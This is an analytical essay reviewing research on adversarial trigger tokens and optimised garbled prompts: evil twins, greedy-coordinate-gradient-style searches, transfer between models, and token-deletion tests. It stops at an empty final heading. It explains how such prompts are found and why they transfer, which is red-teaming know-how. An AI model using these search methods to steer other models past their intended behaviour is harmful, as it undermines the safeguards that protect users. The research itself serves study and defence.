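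Rakotonirina and colleagues call tokens with few substitutes "key tokens". Some substitutes are clearly related in meaning to the original, as when "Iran" replaces "Tehran" or "Irish" replaces "Ireland". Others are related much more loosely, as when "then" replaces "before", or "meeting", "leaving" or "remaining" replaces "forming".

To check this pattern across the prompts, the researchers used word vectors from FastText to measure how similar each token was to its substitutes and how similar the members of each set were to each other. Small sets tended to contain related words, while large sets often didn't. They found the same pattern in ordinary prompts and in the five other models they tested, which had 1 billion to 12 billion parameters.

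I think this is the strongest general evidence that trigger tokens are partly readable, because it connects a token's meaning to its effect without requiring the researchers to interpret the strings. But the effect may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. FastText builds its vectors partly from sequences of letters, so "Ireland" and "Irish" may score as similar partly because of their spelling. The comparison within sets also includes the original token, and a token with no substitutes is bound to be similar to itself, which could make the smallest sets look more coherent than they are.

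Fillers are tokens with many unrelated substitutes. In the chapel prompt, for instance, "app" can replace "tables" without affecting the sentence about the marble floor. The most common members of large sets were word pieces, numbers and parts of names, including "Smith", "Brown" and "Moore".

A filler may still carry some general information. The researchers suggest that other numbers can sometimes replace a number because the prompt needs a date or a quantity but not a particular one. Similarly, any common surname might work where the prompt needs a person. If so, a reader could understand what the position contributes even though its exact content is arbitrary. The pooled list of common substitutes can't confirm this, since it doesn't show whether a position that accepts "Smith" also accepts "35" and "ack". If it does, the prompt probably just needs some token there.

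### Whether people can pick out the important tokens

Small equivalent sets show that some tokens matter more than others, but a person might not be able to tell which ones matter. For their annotation test, the paper's four authors labelled 1,971 tokens from the Pythia-6.9B prompts as important or unimportant.

Tokens they judged important had a median of 2 substitutes. The paper's main text gives a median of 15 for the others, but its detailed results give 35. The higher figure is probably right, because 15 is the median for all tokens, which should lie between the medians of the two groups.

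Important tokens had a lower median number of substitutes than unimportant ones of the same kind, so the annotators weren't simply marking words as important and punctuation as unimportant. Among words and word pieces, the medians were 2 for important tokens and 23 for unimportant ones. Among digits, punctuation and similar tokens, they were 13.5 and 83. Still, the tokens judged important had 163.4 substitutes on average, so the annotators must have marked some that were easy to replace.

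On a sample of 50 tokens, all four annotators agreed 63.3% of the time, and at least three agreed 89.8% of the time. The average set sizes imply that they marked about a third of the tokens as important. If each had done so at random, all four would have agreed on

(1/3)⁴ + (2/3)⁴ ≈ 21%

of the tokens, and at least three would have agreed on about 70%. The real agreement was clearly better than chance, but the annotators still disagreed on more than a third of the sample, which is a lot for people who had studied these prompts closely.

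More seriously, the annotators could see the continuation. One prompt contains "Greece" and leads to a phrase about the Greek Orthodox Church, and "Greece" was marked as important. Anyone could make that match by comparing the two strings, without knowing how the prompt works. The annotators also knew what the study was about, and may have relied on knowing that the last token usually matters.

The result therefore shows that people can often match influential tokens to an output they already know. A test with a hidden continuation would be more informative, especially with annotators from outside the project. It would also help to compare the annotators with a simple program that marks any token resembling a word in the continuation. If the program did as well, the test would mostly be measuring word matching.

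### Whether the parts contribute separately

In an ordinary sentence, changing one word usually changes the meaning in a predictable way. Rakotonirina and colleagues found some garbled prompts that behave similarly. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one of them changes the model's continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada.

To see how general this was, they collected the replacements that changed exactly one word of the continuation, about 3% of the total. They then used FastText to check whether each prompt token was closer in meaning to the old word in the continuation or to the new one. In the example, "Phoenix" should be closer to "Arizona" and "Toronto" to "Canada".

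The replacement token was closer to the new word in 59% of cases, and the original token was in 48%. If tokens contributed their meanings separately, the first figure should be well above 50% and the second well below it. Both are on the expected side of 50%, but the second is only 2 points below.

A rough calculation gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose that the replacement's meaning determines the new word in a share q of cases, that FastText always detects this, and that the other cases are coin flips. Then

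0.59 = q + (1 − q)/2

which gives q = 0.18, or about one case in five. The same calculation for the original token gives 4%. The true shares could be higher, because word vectors are noisy and will miss some real connections.

This is weak evidence that the parts contribute separately. It covers only a small, selected group of replacements, and many of them come from the same prompts, so a few unusually orderly prompts could account for much of the difference. The result also doesn't require anything like grammar, since "Toronto" might make "Canada" more likely by association, wherever it appears in a prompt.

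Larger changes are often hard to interpret. In the prompt about Anne and the painting, when a pair of brackets replaces "creditors", the continuation has Anne take a break from work and go for a walk. The debts disappear, which makes sense because the prompt no longer mentions creditors. But they also disappear when "Im" replaces "Anne", even though "creditors" is still there. In that continuation, the painting goes to a wealthy collector instead.

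A better test would be to make predictions in advance. If "Phoenix" supplies the location, replacing it with "Denver" should produce "Colorado", and replacing it with "Munich" should produce "Germany" or "Bavaria". The researchers could list such predictions for many prompts and count how many came true. A high success rate would be much more persuasive than a small difference in average similarity.

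### Triggers as points near the target text

A trigger might also carry the meaning of its target as a whole, even if its individual tokens are hard to interpret. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) propose that a trigger acts like an embedding for the text it was optimised to produce. An embedding represents a text as a point in space, and similar texts often lie close together. On this proposal, the search finds a string whose point lies in the same region as the target text, so the model continues the string as if it were a meaningful passage on that subject.

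The researchers tested the idea on a small version of GPT-2 with triggers for three topics. The trigger for text claiming that the Earth is flat was "Historical theories earth sphericalitionally". They averaged the model's final-layer representations, which have 768 numbers per token, across each trigger. They did the same for sentences from the target text and for sentences on other subjects. Then they used UMAP to reduce the number of dimensions and measured the distances between the trigger and each group of sentences.

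On average, the triggers were closer to their target text than to most of the unrelated groups. This pattern was fairly stable when the researchers varied UMAP's settings, the distance measure, and the number of dimensions (3 to 250).

However, the Flat Earth trigger was also close to sentences that opposed the theory, and the text it produced sometimes opposed it too. The trigger for a second topic behaved the same way. In both cases, the trigger's position seems to reflect the subject of the text but not the opinion, which is a much less specific meaning than the target had.

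Even the match in subject may have a simple explanation. The Flat Earth trigger contains both "earth" and "spherical", so it should be close to sentences about the shape of the Earth. Averaging makes this problem worse. Suppose that three tokens have the embeddings (6, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), and that the first number represents the topic. Their average is (2, 0), which looks purely on-topic even though two of the three tokens are unrelated to the topic. A useful control would be to remove the obviously relevant words and check whether the remaining tokens are still unusually close to the target.

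The choice of layer also matters, because the model uses the final layer to compute its next-token predictions and the search picked the trigger for making the target text likely. Some similarity at that layer could therefore result from the trigger's success, however the trigger achieved it. An earlier layer would give a fairer test. Ideally, the test would also compute distances on all 768 numbers, since UMAP is better at preserving which points are neighbours than how far apart groups are. Subhash and colleagues warn that reducing the dimensions may give an incomplete picture.

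With these controls, similar embeddings could show that the model represents a garbled trigger similarly to ordinary text on the same subject. That would be evidence against the idea that garbled prompts bypass the model's normal handling of language. It wouldn't show that the similarity causes the output, because two texts can be similar in ways that don't affect the later layers. Testing for a cause would require changing only the part of the trigger's representation that it shares with the target text, then checking whether the model still produces the target.

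## The case that the strings mean something to models but not to people

A string that looks like noise to people might still contain information that language models can use. This is a stronger claim than saying that evil twins work, because a password also works without meaning anything. It implies that models, unlike people, can do new things with the string, such as answer questions about its content.

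Keyu Duan, Yiran Zhao and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

### Strings that models can translate back

Duan and colleagues started with an ordinary sentence S and searched for a garbled string x from which models could reconstruct it. They gave a model x together with an instruction t, such as to translate the text into natural language, and scored x by the probability of getting S back:

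score(x) = sum over models M and instructions t of log P_M(S | x, t)

This is the usual loss with its sign reversed and the original sentence as the target. The sum covers two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, so a token that only exploits a quirk of one model raises it less. The search begins with the words of S in random order, with exclamation marks scattered among them. The rest closely resembles greedy coordinate gradient, except that both models propose swaps. The program turns every candidate back into plain text before scoring it, because the two models divide text into tokens differently.

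One original sentence was "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week." Its garbled version includes "priceungeureau got sich last '#GM;;heidisation Inc. weekestig %}20% durch", as well as "stock", "Gold-Mine" and programming terms such as "preventDefault".

A person can recover much of this sentence, especially one who knows that "durch" is German for "by". They mainly couldn't tell whether the price rose or fell, since nothing in the string clearly stands for "increased". Another sentence was about a company called EcoGardens launching "a new sustainable packaging initiative", and its garbled version contains "nouvelles packstoff". "Nouvelles" is French for "new" and "Packstoff" is German for packaging material. Some of the apparent gibberish is translation, as with "két" and "fünf" in the evil twins.

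### Answering questions from garbled text

The search rewarded only reconstruction, so the researchers tested whether the strings were useful for anything else. They gave models a garbled context followed by a question in plain English.

The contexts came from two collections. For SynContextQA, GPT-3.5 generated made-up facts about companies and people that don't exist, so models couldn't answer from memory. A typical question asks which company launched the packaging initiative. SimGSM8K consists of 100 fairly easy school maths problems, which require a model to combine several pieces of information.

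Five of the models had no part in the search: two versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The table gives average accuracy for these and for the two search models, along with a baseline in which the context is just the shuffled words and exclamation marks that the search started from:

| Context | SynContextQA, search models | SynContextQA, other models | SimGSM8K, search models | SimGSM8K, other models |
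|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Shuffled words | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Garbled by the search | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

The other models kept about 82% of their normal accuracy on SynContextQA and 62% on SimGSM8K. This is evidence against the idea that the strings are passwords, since a password for one task on two small models shouldn't help GPT-4o solve a maths problem.

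NUS Computing's *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025), a feature from the university where much of the work took place, describes the garbled text as "completely unintelligible to humans". But neither the feature nor the paper reports a test with human readers, so the claim that the strings mean nothing to people rests on how they look.

Judging by one of the maths problems, people might do quite well. The original says that Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. The garbled version contains "Carly", "collected", "starfish", "seastar", "each", "arms" and all of the numbers, mixed with words like "algebra" and "dinner". A patient reader asked for the total number of arms could probably guess that the answer is 7 × 5 + 14 = 49. If people given the same contexts and questions scored about as well as the models, there would be no need to suppose the strings have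 a meaning that only models can use.

### What the search adds to the original words

The strings overlap with the original sentences because the search starts from the words in those sentences. Removing those words has little benefit, since a model can easily reproduce a word that is already in its prompt. The original sentence would probably get close to the best possible score. The strings are garbled because the search starts from a shuffled version of the sentence and changes one token at a time. Nothing in the objective favours strings that only a model can understand.

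Duan and colleagues accept that their strings inevitably contain original words. When they started the search without those words and excluded them as candidates, the strings performed much worse. I think this is the biggest problem for their interpretation, because a meaning that only models can use shouldn't depend so heavily on words that people can read. They suggest that a better search method might succeed, which is possible, but nobody has shown it.

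The shuffled baseline is good evidence against the simpler objection that models just pick out the original words. It contains those words too, but the other models scored only 0.54 and 0.27 with it, compared with 0.80 and 0.54 after the search.

It isn't clear what made the strings more accurate. The search may have moved words closer to their original order, repeated important ones or added translations, all of which a person could in principle follow. The result would suggest a hidden meaning only if tokens with no recognisable connection to the sentence also contributed. One could check by keeping the original words and translations in place in the finished strings and replacing everything else with random tokens. If accuracy fell back towards the baseline, the replaced tokens would matter.

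Duan and colleagues ran a different control on the maths problems. They kept the 30%, 50% or 70% of tokens that most influenced the model, in their original order, and deleted the rest. Even with 70% of the tokens, four models scored only 12% to 25%, compared with 41% to 75% with the garbled strings. But the published 70% version of Carly's problem is missing the number 14, so neither a person nor a model could solve it. The garbled version has all the numbers. If the other problems lost information in the same way, the control shows little about hidden meaning.

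The same experiment does suggest that models can ignore irrelevant text. When the researchers scattered random tokens among the 70% that remained, accuracy was about the same, at 16% to 28%. But accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall.

### Filtering noise and restoring order

Duan and colleagues think models handle the strings in two steps, first picking out keywords and then using the context to work out how they fit together.

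The researchers identified the keywords by deleting each token in turn and measuring how much the model's final-layer activations changed at the last position in the text. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tokens that also appear in the original sentence tended to have a larger effect than the others, most of which had little influence.

This finding supports the view that triggers are partly readable at least as well as it supports the researchers' own view. If the tokens that matter most are words from the original sentence, and the model mostly filters out the rest, then the gibberish is noise to the model as well as to people.

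The second step matters more for the claim that models can use something people can't. The researchers added the question one token at a time and compared the model's activations for the garbled and natural versions of a context as they did so. The activations became much more similar once the relevant words of the question appeared. The researchers conclude that the question helps the model organise the keywords. They add that a garbled string might therefore behave differently from its natural version in an unrelated context.

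The measurement is weak evidence that a question helps, though it plausibly would, as it would help a person too. An autoregressive model can't change its activations for earlier tokens after it reads later ones, so the increase in similarity has to come from the question's own tokens. These are identical in both versions, so they would probably raise the similarity even if the question didn't help. A control could pair the garbled context with an unrelated natural one, add the same question to both, and check whether the similarity rises as much.

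The researchers also converted activations from the middle of the network into words. For a garbled sentence with the keywords "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives", the converted text includes "receives a salary", which they take as a sign that the model is restoring the word order. The model could also just be predicting the next word, since "a salary" naturally follows "receives".

### Learning from garbled instructions

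The most surprising result comes from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small set of examples. Duan and colleagues started with LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully prepared answers, used to teach a model to respond like an assistant. They had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, then replaced each one with a garbled version and left the answers alone. They trained three models on the altered set and had GPT-4o compare their responses with those of the same models trained on the natural instructions.

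The models trained on garbled instructions won 49.78% of the comparisons for Llama-3-8B, 47.13% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.22% for Llama-3-70B. The average is 49.71%, practically a tie.

A tie is less impressive if the instructions don't matter much. The answers were still in ordinary English, and a model can learn a lot about how an assistant responds from the answers alone. The researchers therefore also trained models with random tokens or nothing at all in place of the instructions. These are the average scores on a collection of other benchmarks, in per cent:

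| Instructions in training | Llama-3-8B, multiple choice | Llama-3-8B, free-form | Gemma-2-9B, multiple choice | Gemma-2-9B, free-form | Llama-3-70B, multiple choice | Llama-3-70B, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 54.5 | 58.3 | 60.7 | 61.6 | 72.1 | 80.9 |
| Garbled | 55.2 | 55.4 | 62.3 | 60.3 | 70.7 | 79.9 |
| Random tokens | 56.3 | 44.5 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| Empty | 57.9 | 46.7 | 58.2 | 59.2 | 61.1 | 66.2 |

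On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B did better after training with random or empty instructions than with natural or garbled ones. Since an empty instruction has no hidden meaning, similar scores for garbled and natural instructions are informative only on tests where random and empty instructions do clearly worse.

On free-form questions, garbled instructions beat empty ones by 8.7 points for Llama-3-8B and 13.7 points for Llama-3-70B, but by only 1.1 points for Gemma. The Llama models therefore seem to learn something from the garbled instructions that they don't learn from the answers alone. But the comparison has no version with shuffled words, which was the most useful baseline in the question-answering experiment, so the readable words in the garbled instructions could explain the whole advantage.

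A follow-up experiment with maths problems has the same gap. Models trained on garbled problems solved 31.8% of new garbled problems on average, compared with 20.6% for models trained on natural ones. Models can evidently get better at using this kind of text, so the strings must have something in common. They might share only the kinds of code and punctuation that a model should ignore.

### Strings that work on other models

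If a string works on a model not used in the search, its effect can't depend entirely on accidents of the original model. Duan and colleagues take the transfer of their strings as evidence of a general property of language models. But language models are trained on much of the same human writing, so we would expect readable words to transfer too.

Melamed and colleagues gave 100 evil twins found on Vicuna to other models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 3 for how well it answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 of the 100, GPT-4 for 62, Claude 3 Sonnet for 54 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. Vicuna-7B itself got it for 71.

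Gemini Pro did better than Vicuna with prompts tuned for Vicuna, which suggests that the ratings partly measure how well a model guesses the user's request and answers it. In many of the twins the request is easy to guess, because the searches started from GPT-4's fluent suggestions. One published twin reads "letzten bott Five examples ofecommon family valuesily". For a prompt about the saying "I see not the waves but the hand of God", the search returned GPT-4's suggestion unchanged, so the "evil twin" is a normal English question.

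A more informative comparison would include ratings for the original prompts and for GPT-4's suggestions, and separate the twins that share words with the original from those that don't. The low score for Claude 3 Haiku is also ambiguous, because a model that asked the user to clarify a garbled prompt would get a low rating even if it could have made a good guess.

In another experiment, they started searches from arbitrary tokens instead of fluent text. They used seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on the same data in the same order. Prompts found on the smallest model had an average KL divergence from the originals of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on the largest. Prompts found on the largest model averaged 19.7 there.

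In tests by Melamed and colleagues, prompts generally worked better on models closer in size to the one they came from, so part of their effect seems to be specific to the model even when the training data is identical. The researchers report that prompts from large models transfer very well to small ones, since those from the largest model had a divergence of 18.0 on the smallest, slightly lower than on their own model. But every set of prompts had a fairly low divergence on the smallest model, and the largest model's set had the highest (worst) of the seven.

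### Do readable prompts transfer better?

In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) studied both whether prompts transfer between models and whether people can read them. They used AutoPrompt to find five-token prompts for 41 factual relations, such as a person's place of death, and tested them on 15 models.

Most prompts were less accurate on models other than the one they were found on. Those found on BERT-base gave 50.1% correct answers on that model, 47.0% on the larger BERT and 4.7% on the smallest GPT-2. They averaged 26.9% over all 15 models, about the same as always giving the most common answer for each relation.

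The prompts still did better than handwritten ones, averaging about 25% on the 14 models other than BERT-base, compared with about 21% for the handwritten prompts. This is some of the best evidence that a prompt can have a general effect without being a readable instruction. Part of the advantage may come from the training examples, from which the search could have learned what kinds of answer are common for each relation.

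The researchers then changed the search so that one model proposed tokens and another chose between them. With BERT-base proposing and T5-large choosing, the average over the 15 models rose to 29.5%, and the share of real English words in the prompts rose from 81.7% to 86.0%. In the prompt for where something is located, for example, "contrasts slalomgraphers headquartered in" became "specialisedingly based headquarters in".

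Real words might work better on a new model because each type of model has its own vocabulary, and an invented word like "slalomgraphers" may break into different tokens. But the evidence for this is weak. When GPT-2-medium chose the tokens instead of T5-large, the share of English words was even higher, at 88.6%, yet the average accuracy was only 27.0%.

English words can still be irrelevant to the relation, so the researchers used word vectors to measure how much closer in meaning each prompt was to the handwritten prompt for its own relation than to those for other relations. Across six sets of prompts, this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy on the model that proposed the tokens. Six sets are few, but the result fits the view that effective triggers tend to be partly readable. The researchers had also expected the prompts that transferred best to be the closest to the handwritten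 ones, but those prompts were less close than the ones from BERT-base alone.

### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL-E 2

A similar dispute arose over DALL-E 2, a model that generates images from text. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, asked it for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. The picture contained what looked like gibberish, including "Apoploe vesrreaitais". When they used this phrase as a prompt, the model produced pictures of birds.

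They proposed that the model had developed its own vocabulary. A longer phrase beginning "Contarra ccetnxniams" seemed to mean bugs, and joining the two phrases with "eating" in a prompt sometimes produced pictures of birds eating bugs. Unlike trigger tokens, these phrases came from the model's own pictures rather than an automated search, but the question about their meaning is the same.

Daras and Dimakis reported that the phrase for bugs worked in only about half of the images, and that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" sometimes produced flying insects instead of birds when they asked for a different style. They also found that many other phrases gave random images, and that finding reliable ones took a lot of trial and error. With enough phrases to choose from, a few will seem meaningful by chance, but chance is a poor explanation for a phrase that repeatedly produces birds.

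An earlier search for misspelled words from other languages had found none. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, suggested looking at pieces of words instead. DALL-E 2's text encoder splits "Apoploe vesrreaitais" into tokens that include the opening pieces of Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names for the swift and weaver families of birds. If the model learned from captions to connect those pieces with birds, the phrase is linked to birds through real words, in a way few people would notice.

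Millière offers this only as a possible explanation, but he showed that word fragments can have this kind of effect. He combined parts of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for "birds" into "uccoisegeljaros", which led DALL-E 2 to produce images of birds. Similar combinations worked for butterflies, rabbits and cliffs. Because he built each word to produce a particular subject, these results are more convincing than an explanation someone comes up with after seeing the images.

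The effect varies between models. "Farpapmaripterling", made from words for "butterfly", produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini, a separate model. "Maripofarterling", made from similar parts, produced butterflies in both.

Most people would find these words meaningless, so in an everyday sense they mean something only to the model. But someone who knew the languages could work out where the meaning came from, so "hidden vocabulary" is a misleading name. It is still unclear whether this is also true of "Apoploe vesrreaitais". A direct test would replace only the pieces it shares with the names of bird families and check whether birds still appear in the images.

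## How many of the tokens matter: deletion, replacement and pruning compared

Looking for meaning in a trigger token makes sense only if the token affects the output. Researchers test this by changing a prompt and comparing the outputs, but their findings seem to conflict. Melamed and colleagues concluded in the evil-twins paper that optimised prompts depend on all of their tokens, whereas Rakotonirina and colleagues could usually delete some without changing the output. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the two groups altered the prompts and what they counted as a changed output.

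### Four tests

The simplest test is to delete one token and keep the rest. Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with the influence score, sᵢ = KL(p ‖ p₋ᵢ), where p₋ᵢ is the prompt p without token i.

Classifiers have a simpler version. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define a word's importance as the drop in the model's confidence when the word is missing:

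importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

Here y is the label the model predicted for the full text x. If the probability of y falls from 90% to 60%, the importance is 0.3.

Deleting a token also brings its neighbours together, which can change the output even if the token carried no information. Replacing the token avoids this problem. In the evil-twins paper, Melamed and colleagues replaced the token with an "unknown" marker, a special token that stands for text outside the model's vocabulary. Rakotonirina and colleagues used 10,000 substitutes, which also shows how specific the token has to be.

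Before trying these replacements, Rakotonirina and colleagues shortened their prompts by greedy pruning:

1. Delete each token in turn and run the model on every shortened prompt.
2. Keep a shortened prompt that still produces the original continuation, choosing at random if there are several.
3. Repeat with that prompt until every further deletion changes the continuation or only one token is left.

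The tests answer different questions, and some take far more computation than others:

| Test | Question | Altered prompts to test, for ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one token | Does the output change if only this token is missing? | 10 |
| Replace it with the "unknown" marker | Does the output change if this position holds an uninformative token? | 10 |
| Replace it with 10,000 alternatives | How specific does the token have to be? | 100,000 |
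| Greedy pruning | How short can the prompt get through one deletion at a time? | up to 54 |

### When either of two tokens is enough

Single deletions can miss tokens that do the same job. In this invented example, the prompt is "snow vorp ski" and the model can answer only "winter" or "summer":

| Tokens deleted | Probability of "winter" | KL divergence from the full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 0 |
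| snow | 90% | 0 |
| vorp | 90% | 0 |
| ski | 90% | 0 |
| snow and ski | 10% | 1.76 |

The model needs either "snow" or "ski", and only "vorp" does nothing. But all three tokens have an influence score of zero, which makes it look as if none of them matters.

Greedy pruning handles this case better. It removes "vorp" and one of the two useful words, then stops because removing the other would change the answer. The final length is right, but which word remains is random. Someone who saw only the pruned prompt "ski" might wrongly conclude that "snow" was irrelevant. Repeating the pruning with different random choices would reveal the mistake.

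Pruning can also stop too early. For example, if removing one of a pair of quotation marks changes the output but removing both does not, deleting one token at a time will never remove the pair. The number of tokens that pruning removes is therefore a lower bound on the number that could be removed.

Feng and colleagues found that a word's importance can change abruptly as other words are removed. They repeatedly removed the least important word from a question about which company had won a free advertisement. In a single step, "advertisement" went from the most important remaining word to the least important. A single set of scores for the full prompt can't show such changes.

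### Where the two studies differ

Melamed and colleagues tested the "unknown" marker on only the first six tokens of each prompt. The marker generally disturbed the twins more than the original prompts, and in the Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2 models, very few replacements in a twin left the KL divergence at zero.

Rakotonirina and colleagues shortened 73.2% of their 208 prompts for Pythia-6.9B, removing an average of 2.6 out of 10 tokens. If that average covers only the shortened prompts, they removed about 19% of all tokens (0.732 × 2.6/10), which matches the roughly 20% they report.

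Their figures on types of token provide a separate check. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar tokens made up 46.6% of the tokens they removed, 24.1% of those they kept and 28.4% of the total. If d is the share removed, then

0.466d + 0.241(1 − d) = 0.284

which also gives d ≈ 0.19.

The most important difference between the studies is probably how they measure change. Rakotonirina and colleagues had the model always choose the most probable next token, so the continuation stays the same as long as each of its tokens remains the most probable. If a model gives "rain" a probability of 60%, "snow" 30% and "wind" 10%, and deleting a trigger token changes these to 45%, 40% and 15%, the model still continues with "rain", so the trigger token counts as prunable.

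The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities is about 0.05. Small shifts like this would add up to about 4.6 over a 100-token document, slightly more than the divergence of 4.4 between the star-formation prompt and its twin. Hardly any token will have exactly no effect by this measure, so the scarcity of zeros in the evil-twins paper is only weak evidence that nearly every token matters a lot.

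The "unknown" marker is also a poor substitute for an ordinary word. It rarely appears in current models' training data, because their tokenisers can usually split an unfamiliar word into known pieces. It may therefore disturb the output in a position where many ordinary words would not.

Any test that tries only one substitute per token has a similar problem. In Rakotonirina and colleagues' pruned prompts, an average of about 303 of the 10,000 substitutes for a token left the continuation unchanged. A substitute picked at random would therefore change the continuation about 97% of the time, making almost every token look indispensable.

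But the marker was just as strange in the original prompts, so that doesn't explain why the twins changed more. The limit of six positions doesn't explain it well either. Rakotonirina and colleagues found early tokens the easiest to delete, so leaving out the end of a prompt should make individual tokens look less important. The limit may still have distorted the comparison with natural prompts. In "Identify the associations to the following word: eternity", the subject comes after the sixth token, so none of the replacements would have removed it.

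Some of the disagreement may be real. An evil twin has to match a whole distribution of outputs, which plausibly requires more information than producing one short continuation, so it may need more of its tokens.

The choice of which token to delete matters too. Cherepanova and Zou report in *Talking Nonsense* (2024) that deleting or replacing one token broke over 70% of the optimised prompts that had worked. This can be consistent with shortening 73% of prompts by pruning, because pruning searches for removable tokens. If about two tokens in ten are removable, deleting one at random should break roughly 80% of prompts.

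### Influence scores for whole prompts

The 2025 paper by Melamed and colleagues makes their earlier conclusion look too strong. They again used the KL divergence and the evil-twins method, but deleted tokens across the whole prompt. Deleting the most influential token had a very large effect, while deleting most of the others had little.

One of their models was trained only on simple stories for small children, and each of its tokens was a whole word or punctuation mark. For the prompt "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the search found a 20-token replacement that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ends "glanced dancers." The full stop has an influence score of 16.23, "Bee" has 2.75, "dancers" has 0.74, and each of the other 17 tokens has at most 0.74.

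One of those 17 is "Tom". Deleting it from the optimised prompt has little effect, although its score of 7.65 in the original prompt makes its appearance in the optimised one look like a clear lexical relation. Perhaps the model makes little use of the name in this prompt, or perhaps another token, such as the name "Dickie", compensates for its absence. Deleting both names would help to decide between these explanations.

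An example from Pythia-1.4B shows a clearer link to the original prompt, which asks for the web address of a website that recommends books. "URL" is the second most influential token in the optimised prompt, with a score of 2.65. The optimised prompt also repeats "books" from the original, but that token scores at most 0.77.

The seventeen tokens with small individual effects might still have a large effect together, especially if some can stand in for others. One could test this by deleting all seventeen at once and comparing the effect with the sum of their individual scores.

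### A rough count for a ten-token prompt

The combined results for Pythia-6.9B suggest that about two tokens in a typical ten-token prompt can be pruned. Of the remaining eight, about three have more than 50 working substitutes among the 10,000 candidates, since 34% of words and word pieces and 55% of other tokens do. The last five have no more than 50 each, so they are the best places to look for a specific meaning.

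The cut-off of 50 is arbitrary, and a token with 60 related substitutes might be more meaningful than one with 40 unrelated ones. Still, the estimate is consistent with both views, since most of the tokens have to be present in some form but only about half have to be fairly specific.

Pruning can also make a prompt easier to read. Rakotonirina and colleagues could remove "proper", "SP 184" and "Mat" from one prompt for the continuation "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing". That left "pulls", "Ryan", "critics", "embry" and an opening quotation mark. "Critics" is obviously connected to a film review, and the quotation mark suits a quoted opinion, but "embry" is still unexplained.

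Pruning typically kept tokens such as "British", "King" and "inaugural", and removed tokens such as "was", "for" and an opening bracket. It therefore removes some readable words along with the gibberish, though those words indicate little about the subject of the continuation.

### Natural prompts have more tokens to spare

Unused tokens also occur in natural prompts, not only in those produced by automated search, which has to fill a fixed number of positions. Rakotonirina and colleagues pruned the Wikipedia passages from which they had obtained the target continuations. They could shorten more than 99.5% of these passages without changing the continuation, removing an average of 23.8 of 39 tokens, or 61%.

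In 95% of the prompts, at least one of the last ten tokens was removable. For example, the model completes "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third" with "of which would come from the Treasury", and it gives the same completion without "the Government for". What remained of the natural prompts often read like a telegram or a list of words.

A long passage has more room for unnecessary detail than a ten-token prompt, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But even after pruning, the natural prompts averaged about 15 tokens and the optimised ones about eight, which means the search had found shorter ways to get the same output.

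Both studies suggest that optimised prompts depend on more of their tokens than natural prompts do, though not on all of them. Melamed and colleagues found natural prompts less sensitive to replacement, and Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete a larger share of tokens from natural prompts than from optimised ones.

We would expect this sensitivity to deletion if the search packs useful information into a limited space. Ordinary sentences repeat information and include words that grammar requires, so a model can often recover what is missing. Deleting a word is also more likely to ruin a telegram than a long letter, though people can read both, so sensitivity to deletion is poor evidence that a trigger is unreadable.

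### Differences between models

Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated the pruning with five other models. The average number of deletions for OLMo-7B-Instruct was 0.4, although a prompt that got shorter must have lost at least one token, so that average must include the prompts that they couldn't shorten. The averages for the other four models probably do too. The table converts all the figures to the same basis under that assumption:

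| Model | Prompts | Share shortened | Tokens removed, all prompts | Tokens removed, shortened prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,473 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 208 | 73% | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Pythia-12B | 129 | 86% | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| OLMo-1B | 500 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 115 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 104 | 27% | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Larger Pythia models had more prunable tokens, but the two OLMo base models had the same number despite differing in size. OLMo-7B-Instruct, which had further training to follow instructions, had by far the fewest. It was the only instruction-tuned model, so it is hard to say whether that training was responsible. Its targets may instead have been harder for the searches to produce, leaving fewer tokens that could be pruned.

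The share of prunable tokens also depends on the prompt length the researchers chose. They report that prompts of more than ten tokens only contained more useless tokens, while shorter prompts usually weren't enough to find the target. It is slightly puzzling, then, that many of the ten-token prompts still worked after pruning. Extra positions probably help during the search by allowing more possible swaps, even if the finished prompt doesn't need them.

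A trigger may also need different tokens on different models, as the shortened "where" trigger from Wallace and colleagues showed. On the same model with different word vectors, removing "time", "about", "may" and "british" from the "when" trigger raised its success rate from 31.4% to 42.8%. "Time" and "about" are among the most sensible words in that trigger, so a readable word can be unhelpful on another model.

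### Deleting tokens from AutoPrompt prompts

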